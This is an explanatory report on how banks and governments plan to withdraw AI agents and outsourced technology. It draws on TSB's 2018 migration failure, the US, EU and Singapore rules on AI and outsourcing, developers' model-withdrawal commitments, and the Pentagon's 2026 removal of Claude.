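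The European Central Bank says it has found deficiencies in how euro-area banks outsource ICT services that the banks need to remedy, and it made this part of its supervisory priorities for 2024 to 2026. The finding covers outsourcing generally and doesn't show how often banks pass exit tests.

### TSB's planned exit in 2018

The best-documented British example of a bank leaving a technology provider went badly. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer platform. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why it fined TSB, the bank could have stayed on that platform until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. The exit was planned years before the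 deadline, and Lloyds was still in business and involved in the move.

TSB put itself under time pressure by choosing November 2017 as its target and fitting the work to that date, which it later admitted was "based on very little information". When the work fell behind, TSB decided in September 2017 to plan again. Nine days later it announced a move in early 2018, almost a month before its board approved the new plan. That plan soon slipped too. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), tests that should have run one after another ran at the same time or with reduced scope. Testing finished the day before the decision to migrate.

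TSB still did a lot of testing. The bank's response to an independent review, TSB (2019), lists nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. It had also moved cash machines, card payments and its mobile app in earlier stages, so it had gone as far as the partial live switches described above. But 1,600 people is about 0.03% of its customers. The law firm Slaughter and May, which conducted the review, concluded that the live trials were too small to reveal the problems that the full customer base would cause, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

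The most important omission was in the testing of two new data centres, which were both supposed to handle customers at once so that key systems would keep running if one centre failed. TSB had planned to test its online services with both centres active. Weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB agreed informally. Nobody documented the decision or took it to the responsible committee. According to Tech Monitor, which quotes the Slaughter and May report, TSB was running such tests on systems that already supported live services, which limited what it could try. TSB's IT staff considered the risk that the test would disrupt those services but not the risk of skipping it. The two centres turned out to have inconsistent configurations, and the FCA found that the missing test would probably have exposed the fault.

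TSB also relied on assurances from SABIS, which depended on 85 outside companies. SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, and cited confirmations from its most important subcontractors. The PRA found that these confirmations were partly statements of expectation, and that TSB hadn't checked whether SABIS had examined them critically.

TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived correctly, but customers couldn't reliably use the new platform. When internet and mobile banking failed, they turned to telephone lines and branches, which also had faults and couldn't cope with the numbers. The disruption affected all 550 branches. TSB could not realistically return to the Lloyds platform once the data had moved. Its crisis rehearsals had assumed that staff would fix problems within a few days, and its written instructions for incidents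 covered only the first 48 hours. Normal service didn't fully return until 10 December, more than seven months later.

In its results for the year, TSB (2019) put the cost of the aftermath at £330.2 million:

- £125.2 million for compensating customers and putting things right;
- £122.4 million for extra staff and advisers to repair the systems;
- £49.1 million in fraud and operational losses;
- £33.5 million in income given up, mainly through waived fees and charges.

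TSB provisionally recovered £153 million from SABIS. Around 80,000 customers moved their accounts elsewhere that year, up from 50,000 the year before. In 2022 the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The PRA also fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620, after a discount for settling, according to its *Final Notice* (2023).

Slaughter and May's report concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS was ready, and that the board hadn't properly considered the risks of moving almost everything in one weekend. TSB's board disputes parts of the report. It emphasises that the data centres were inconsistent when they were supposed to be identical, and says the evidence it had at the time indicated readiness. The FCA's finding weakens that defence, since the evidence looked reassuring partly because TSB had skipped the test most likely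 to contradict it.

A bank replacing one agent faces a much smaller job than TSB did, but some of TSB's problems would still carry over. TSB's data moved correctly from Lloyds, and the trouble came from the new platform. A bank that tests only whether it can get its records back from an agent's provider would miss a similar fault in the replacement. The fallback may also face more work than the agent ever did, so testing it at normal volume would be too easy. If the replacement wrongly blocks thousands of cards, customers will call, and investigators can't review alerts while they're answering those calls.

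TSB's difficulty in returning to its old system is easier to avoid. IBM, which TSB brought in to help with repairs, described a comparable project in which the bank involved ran several trial migrations, reversed each one, and then opened the new system to staff before customers. In a planned exit, a bank can keep the old agent ready to resume until the replacement has handled the full workload for some weeks. In a stressed exit, the old agent may not be available, so the bank has to find the replacement's faults beforehand.

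### Is a full test possible?

Some firms doubt that they can fully test an exit from a large cloud provider. WatersTechnology's *EU Firms Seek Clarity on Tech Requirements for Incoming Cloud Guidelines* reports that uncertainty over how to test exit strategies was holding up firms' preparations for EU securities-market guidelines on cloud outsourcing. A complete test would mean building a second version of the bank's systems, moving its data and serving its customers from there, which is nearly the same as leaving. In 2018 alone, TSB recorded £417.3 million in costs of preparing for its migration, though it also received £318.3 million in related income from Lloyds. No bank would spend that much on a test, and the test itself could cause an outage.

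The PRA accepts much of this. It expects firms to test stressed exit plans "as far as possible" and to take "reasonable steps". It also expects them to include exit tests, where possible and relevant, in their wider testing of whether their services can survive severe but plausible events, and to update their plans with what they learn.

This is a sensible standard, but a bank could abuse it by treating anything expensive as impossible. To guard against this, the bank could list every step it hasn't tested, with the reason and the name of the manager who accepted the risk. Such a list might not have changed TSB's decision to test only one data centre, but the board would have known about it. A bank could then look for a partial test of each untested step. If it can't move all its data, it can move one product's data and measure how long that takes, though the time needed to move everything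 may not be proportional.

The cost objection is weaker for a single agent than for a bank's entire cloud platform. Moving 5% of fraud alerts to another system for a week takes planning and some money, but it doesn't require duplicating all of the bank's systems. The cost of leaving a cloud provider therefore doesn't excuse a firm that has never tried this smaller test.

### When every customer leaves at once

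A bank that tests alone can't tell whether its competitors are counting on the same spare capacity. Suppose ten banks use the same provider for their fraud agents and have all named the same second developer as their fallback, but that developer has spare computing capacity for only three of them. Each bank runs a full live switch in a different month, and all ten tests succeed. If the provider then fails, seven of the banks have no fallback. They could discover this beforehand only by comparing plans, testing together or asking the second developer how much capacity it has promised to others. Paying to reserve capacity would help an individual bank but leave less for the rest.

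Supervisors and providers disagree about how concentrated the market is. In the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that cloud services aren't concentrated. It lists a dozen or so competitors, says most customers use several IT providers and calls its own failure "incredibly remote". The ECB replies, without giving figures, that banks' outsourcing registers show a threat of increased concentration among a few major providers, especially once subcontractors are included. The two positions are partly compatible, because a market can have many sellers while the largest banks all buy from the same few. For an exit plan, which providers the banks use matters more than how many exist, since few of the others may be able to take on a large bank's work at short notice.

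The EU register helps supervisors see some of this. For a service that supports a critical or important function, the European Union requires firms to record the subcontractors whose disruption would affect the service and rank them by their position in the supply chain. A bank might list the company that sells the fraud agent at rank one, the developer of its model at rank two and the cloud company that runs the model at rank three. Supervisors can then find out if forty banks with different agents rely on the same cloud company. The register is less useful for spotting whether many banks would turn to the same fallback, because firms must report whether they have identified an alternative provider but don't have to name it.

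Governments have also given supervisors more direct powers over the most important providers. The EU oversees designated providers under DORA, and the UK has a similar critical third parties regime involving the Treasury, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. Burgess and colleagues expected both regimes to give regulators a clearer view of concentration across the financial industry, which no single bank can get from its own contracts.

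A bank still needs an exit plan under either regime. Supervisors can press a designated provider to fix weaknesses, which makes some failures less likely, but this doesn't help if a government bans the provider's product.

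## What do rules written for AI ask about withdrawal?

The outsourcing rules apply to an AI agent only because an outside company supplies it. Lawmakers and supervisors have also begun writing rules for AI itself, which apply because of what a system does, regardless of who built it. Few of these rules require anyone to plan a withdrawal. The EU's AI Act can make an organisation stop using a dangerous system, but most of the advice on how to keep operating without a system is voluntary or consists of questions from bank examiners.

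### US model guidance leaves agents out

For fifteen years, US banks managed their models under guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. These models were usually statistical formulas, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. The guidance advised banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable, which is part of what an exit plan for an agent has to cover.

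On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) announced the new version. It covers statistical models and simpler kinds of AI but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

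Banks still have to manage their agents. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool outside the guidance. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the revision as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

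Because of the exclusion, the guidance doesn't apply if the bank replaces its fraud agent with another agent. It also doesn't apply to a fixed rule that blocks large foreign payments, because the agencies exclude simple rule-based software too. Oddly, it does apply if the bank goes back to an older statistical model that scores each payment for fraud, at least for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, where the agencies consider the guidance most relevant.

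One passage on those statistical models would be useful in any stressed exit. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may force it to start sooner. They then advise the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people involved, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. A bank could sensibly do the same with an emergency replacement agent, though it would be acting on its own initiative.

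The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the exclusion leaves every existing department, from procurement to internal audit, to work out its own part in governing agents. It asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. A bank that can't do this would also struggle to withdraw an agent quickly, since it would have to find out who understands the agent before deciding how to remove it.

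The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

### What bank examiners ask

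Regulators have begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations anyway, according to a 12 June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, in writing as well as in person, according to Tolomia's summary of the report in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026).

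Several of the reported questions bear on withdrawal:

- whether the bank has an emergency shutdown, or "kill switch", that can disable a system;
- which people or roles may step in when a system fails;
- whether the bank has documented backup plans;
- how the bank would disentangle itself from a vendor whose system is compromised;
- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet standards of governance and security comparable to the bank's own.

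A bank that could answer all five questions would have much of an exit plan. But the question about compromised vendors is narrower than the UK and EU exit rules, because a provider can go bankrupt while its system still works.

These questions have less force than rules. Tolomia writes that the agencies have treated the process mainly as fact-finding and have not required particular practices. The press reports also don't describe what would count as a good answer, such as whether the bank must have tested its backup plan or how quickly the plan has to work. Still, the questions probably encourage some planning, because a bank with no answer would reveal a weakness to officials who can act against unsafe practices.

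By October the questions had widened. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they used AI agents in cyber defence. The last two questions matter for withdrawal, even if the regulators asked them for other reasons. A government may ban a foreign model at short notice, and a bank that defends itself with agents may have to remove one during an attack, when it needs the agent most.

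In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this material could reach many banks too small for the April guidance.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC published a more detailed guide for its own examiners on 4 November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026) announced a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in normal business. Following an executive order, the OCC now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term includes quite ordinary systems. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out.

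The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars". The resilience pillar concerns a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remedy an agent's failure while critical business processes continue. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), under the operational resilience component a bank may document and test its arrangements for suspension, continuity and recovery, among other things, for more consequential or autonomous uses. The approach may also cover fallback processes.

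This is close to an exit plan for an agent, because the same set of tests covers stopping the agent and continuing the work. The bank with the fraud agent could switch it off for an afternoon and check that the fixed rule starts on time. The component also covers outside agents that use the bank's own channels, such as a customer's agent that makes payments through the bank's app. The bank can't withdraw somebody else's agent, but it may need a way to block the agent without locking out the customer.

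Other components would help a bank prepare to withdraw an agent. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may record which data and systems an agent can access, what actions it can take and which circumstances may require its suspension. This record would give the bank the list of connections it needs for a withdrawal and a first draft of the conditions that would trigger one. The data governance component covers data created while the agent runs, including logs and embeddings (the lists of numbers held in a vector store). A bank that keeps track of this data is less likely to leave the agent's working knowledge with the provider.

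The OCC treats third-party and vendor risk as a separate component under assurance, the pillar for evidence that controls continue to work. A bank would have to connect vendor risk to resilience on its own. Evidence that a vendor's controls work is valuable, but it doesn't show that the bank could operate without the vendor.

The framework also illustrates how banks could sort AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency they have transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and stronger resilience measures.

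By this reasoning, the fraud agent deserves close attention because it can block a customer's card without anyone's approval. But the harm an agent could do is only a rough guide to how hard it would be to remove. An accurate, closely supervised agent might rank as fairly safe even though the bank's staff have forgotten how to do the agent's work. Morrison Foerster lists interdependencies as one factor a bank may consider, which would capture part of this difficulty. A bank could also rate how long each agent would take to remove.

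The OCC says that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster point out that it still shows banks what examiners may consider. A prudent bank will probably treat it as a list of likely questions. If a bank has no tested fallback for an important agent, an examiner can raise the matter but can't cite the framework as a standard that the bank has broken.

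### Pressure from supervisors in Europe and Singapore

Three people told Anand and colleagues that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The supervisors reportedly fear that advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months.

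This pressure seems to be mostly about recovering from cyberattacks, although the report also mentions growing attention to dependence on outside technology providers. A bank that can rebuild its systems from clean copies after an attack also has the data it would need to leave an agent's provider, but, as with a disaster-recovery test, this doesn't show that it could work without the agent. The report relies on anonymous sources and shouldn't be read as a new requirement for AI exit plans.

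The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial firms, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers AI agents as well as older systems. Under it, firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The reliance rating is the most relevant to withdrawal. MAS proposed giving firms twelve months to adapt after it issued the final version. Its guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses that firm's risk.

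### The EU AI Act's duties to stop

The EU AI Act is binding and applies well beyond banking. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and scoring individuals' creditworthiness. These duties would cover a bank's lending agent. The entry on credit scoring exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so the fraud agent would probably not be covered, even though it can stop a customer from paying for food.

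Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave a payment unfinished or a customer record partly updated.

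Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. For example, if a bank discovered that its lending agent was rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, it would have to stop using the agent. Loan applications would keep arriving, but Article 26 doesn't require the bank to have anyone ready to deal with them.

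The original text of the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. Organisations should therefore check which dates are in force.

The Act could also force a withdrawal on organisations that have done nothing wrong. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind an agent, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider, which could give customers some warning, but Article 93 doesn't guarantee them a transition period. A recall would be a stressed exit for them even if the provider remained solvent and willing to help.

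### US guidance for organisations outside banking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the most useful advice on keeping work going. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and suits any kind of organisation. It recommends setting procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, and making clear who is responsible for deactivating a system whose performance or results don't match its intended use. It also recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from third parties.

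In a 2024 companion document on generative AI, NIST advises organisations to set criteria in advance for deactivating a system and to consider which other systems depend on it. When they switch a system off, they should tell the people affected why and what alternative processes are available. NIST also suggests testing fallback technologies and recognises that the fallback may be manual processing. It advises organisations to review their contracts so that a vendor can't arbitrarily end a critical AI service.

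An organisation that followed all of this would have most of the parts of an exit plan. But NIST lets the organisation decide how long the work can stop, and nobody has to check that decision. A company could write "staff will process cases manually" and comply on paper without checking that it has enough staff to do so.

The US government has firmer rules for its own purchases. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which tells federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is too costly or difficult to leave. The protections include contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models elsewhere, and transparent pricing. Agencies had to apply the memorandum to new solicitations from autumn 2025, so older contracts may lack these terms until renewal.

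"Portability" can be of little use when an agency only rents the model its agent runs on. The agency may be able to keep the agent's records and instructions, but it would then have to make them work with a different model. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it doesn't protect the military and intelligence networks where a sudden withdrawal could do the most harm.

### What developers plan when they pull a model

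A developer may need to withdraw a model from all its customers at once. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed an early plan for doing this when a model turns out to be very dangerous after release. They based it on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. The developer would prepare, monitor the model, act when it found a problem, and then recover and learn from the incident.

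Shutting the model down is the most drastic of the measures they describe. A developer could first block particular users, limit how often customers may call the model, remove a capability or prohibit certain uses. If the developer halves the number of calls the fraud agent can make to the model, the bank can send the most urgent alerts to the agent and the rest to investigators, whereas a full shutdown would force it to move all the agent's work elsewhere.

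The proposal works only if the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take back their copies. An organisation that runs such a model on its own computers is therefore safer from a sudden shutdown, but it has to notice for itself that the model is dangerous and decide to stop using it.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams also recommend that developers get their customers' agreement to these measures in advance. This makes sense for public safety, because a developer that fears being sued may hesitate to cut off a dangerous model. But it conflicts with what bank supervisors want. A bank asks for a transition period, and a developer can't responsibly promise ninety more days of a model it has just found to be dangerous. Both aims can be met only if the customer has something else to switch to.

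In the second version of its safety framework, published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would withdraw a model that had crossed one of its danger thresholds if it couldn't adequately protect the model, and replace it with a less capable one. Customers might then still have a model to call. But Anthropic made this commitment to limit danger to the public, and didn't promise that customers' agents would keep working on the replacement. An agent that depended on the stronger model's abilities might fail at once, or make more mistakes without anyone noticing.

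The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Its 2025 chapter on safety and security commits signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The commitment is about reducing those risks, and continuity for customers remains a matter for their contracts.

Developers give more warning when they retire a model because it is old. Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least sixty days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is useful for a planned exit if the customer can move within that time. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves). This makes it possible to bring a model back, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep serving it.

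### What is missing compared with bank exit rules

Suppose a recruitment company uses an agent to shortlist candidates for several hundred employers. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the company must be able to stop the agent, and must suspend it if it appears to discriminate. But Articles 14 and 26 don't require the company to decide how many days its clients can wait for a shortlist, keep enough recruiters who can read applications, or rehearse handing the work over to them. If the company loses the agent because the provider goes bankrupt, the duty to suspend doesn't arise.

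If the agent supported an important enough service, the EU's DORA or the PRA's outsourcing rules would require a bank to plan for the provider's bankruptcy. But those rules may not require an exit plan for an agent that the bank builds around an open model and runs on its own computers, because there may be no outside provider to leave. The bank would still have general duties to keep important services running. Such an agent could be just as deeply embedded as a rented one, and the bank might have to remove it just as quickly if it behaved unsafely.

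The AI rules also require little of providers once a customer has to leave. Unlike DORA, Articles 14, 26 and 93 of the AI Act give customers no right to a transition period or to the return of their data. Outside finance, a company that wants sixty or ninety days of continued service, or a usable copy of its agent's memory, generally has to negotiate for it before signing the contract.

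## What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude?

In February 2026 the US government banned Claude while the military was using it in a war with Iran. The Pentagon then spent about seven months moving its classified systems to other models. It faced the same problem as a bank that has to leave a provider while essential work continues, though it wasn't following bank rules. Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in how the removal looks, or from staff who spoke anonymously.

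### The dispute and the ban

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and held that a supplier shouldn't restrict what the military may lawfully do. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused two, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It believed that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of taking people out of targeting decisions.

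The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the Pentagon's systems if officials preferred another vendor. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. So three days before the ban, a commander couldn't have known whether to prepare to lose Claude or to keep it on new terms.

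On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the government normally reserves for firms associated with foreign adversaries (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, the Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March, and on 5 March it said publicly that the designation applied "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026).

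The Pentagon nevertheless kept using Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic complained in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. Whatever its legal merits, this arrangement gave the Pentagon the kind of transition period that a bank has to negotiate in advance. Anthropic was also willing to help. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying it was a priority that troops weren't "deprived of important tools" during major combat.

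### How Claude was embedded

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It reached classified networks through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to the military. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) describes Claude as the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) to run on such networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting.

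Rivals without that approval couldn't quickly take over. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems in early March 2026, although OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply theirs.

A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them and finding patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. If he is right, the Pentagon had set a pace of operations that relied on AI. Analysts could still have read the reports themselves, but probably not fast enough to process a thousand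 targets a day.

Claude's deepest known connection to the Pentagon was through Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Reuters reported in an article carried by Air Force Times that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, staff used Claude Code to write software and created their own agents to search vast amounts of data.

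A Pentagon AI chief said that by September Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems that the military had used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Palantir could change the model inside Maven without bringing those systems back, but each one the military retires leaves one fewer fallback if Maven itself stops working.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It worked on top of existing software in tightly controlled places and couldn't issue a weapon command. The agents that staff built could carry out several steps of data work, but a person still decided what to do with the result. That made Claude easier to remove than the invented fraud agent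 in the earlier sections, which blocks cards on its own.

### Why removal was harder than changing the model

Changing the model itself was apparently quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (17 March 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran.

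Recertification was one expected source of delay, because reviewers must approve a new system before it can run on a military network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. On that estimate, a six-month phase-out would have ended long before the approval. Another contractor expected the process to take months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office took "months and months and months".

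Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, according to one of Reuters' sources. The workflows contained instructions that developers had written and tested with Claude, so a different model might process them incorrectly or return results in a format the next step couldn't use. Developers elsewhere were frustrated that they would lose the agents they had built.

In the meantime, some work became slower. One official said staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former tasks by hand, including querying large datasets, so the Pentagon had a manual fallback for part of the work. Nobody told Reuters how many staff this involved, how much longer the queries took or whether anyone missed something important as a result.

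The people who knew Claude best had learned through use which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn feared that they would trust the new model too much at first, because they would be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A security review wouldn't remove this risk, because the risk comes from users' habits.

### Why some staff delayed

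Many of the people who had to carry out the order thought it was a mistake. Reuters' sources generally considered Claude better than the alternatives, and one contractor said that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows, which added to what someone would later have to remove.

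Others expected the ban to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay because they believed the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. That belief had some basis, since the California court found that immediately after the ban the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and describing the two sides as "very close". Officials and contractors were also debating whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

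Staff who expect a suspension will sensibly keep the old connections, prompts and accounts, while those who expect a withdrawal should delete them and spend their time on the replacement. The Pentagon's leaders had ordered a withdrawal, but some of those carrying it out were preparing for a suspension. To meet a deadline, an organisation has to tell its staff which it intends, and its negotiations have to be consistent with what it tells them.

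### Exemptions and the order of removal

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent senior leaders the first detailed instructions in a memo dated 6 March, which gave them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Units requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

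The exemption made each unit assess whether it could replace Claude only after it had come to depend on it, whereas bank supervisors want that assessment done before a contract begins. The exemption was still useful because it let the Pentagon set one deadline for everyone without forcing a unit to abandon a critical task. But it also gave units a reason to argue that they had no alternative. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

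Davies told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. That order makes sense if the product itself is dangerous, because sabotage would do the most damage in those systems. If the main danger is an interruption, it makes more sense to practise on less important systems first. The Pentagon's sequence was consistent with its justification for the ban, which was a security threat. A bank leaving an insolvent provider would not have that reason to begin with its payment systems.

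### Finding Claude in other companies' software

The ban also covered companies that worked for the Pentagon. Hegseth's first announcement barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government later limited this to their defence work. Under the March memo, contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied by the 180-day deadline.

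To certify this, a contractor first had to find out where it used Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that this was difficult because software companies buy from and partner with one another, so the user of a program may not know that it relies on Anthropic. Turner gave an even harder example, in which a contractor has to show that its software contains no open-source code from Anthropic. A search of the contractor's invoices would find a subscription to Claude but would miss both the open-source code and other companies' programs that rely on Anthropic.

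The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to look for Anthropic products anywhere in their systems and report them through an online form. Its 9 July notice gave them until 1 August to report the products and until 1 September to finish removing them. The laboratory had told some contractors earlier, but a contractor that first learned of the requirement from this notice had 23 days to make an inventory and another month to remove the products.

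### How the deadline moved

The Pentagon's deadline moved twice, by 33 days in total. The research laboratory set its own deadline earlier to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

| Date of instruction | Issued by | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | Six months | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies | 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies | 180 days | 29 September |
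| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, for its contractors | 54 days | 1 September |

Davies' second memo was almost identical to her first, but it no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The 180 days now ran from the second memo's date, which gave everyone 27 more days.

Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long, until 21 May, 49 days after the second memo. By then, more than a quarter of the 180 days had passed. An exit plan that assumed staff would start work on the day of the decision would have been wrong here by weeks. Organisations can avoid some of this delay by drafting each department's instructions beforehand, leaving only the date and product name blank.

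### Had Claude gone by October?

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

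The BBC's sources, however, said that Claude was still in Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, only days earlier. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Palantir could have switched most users to another model months before while a few workflows continued to call Claude. But Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved, so if the BBC's sources were right, he overstated the progress.

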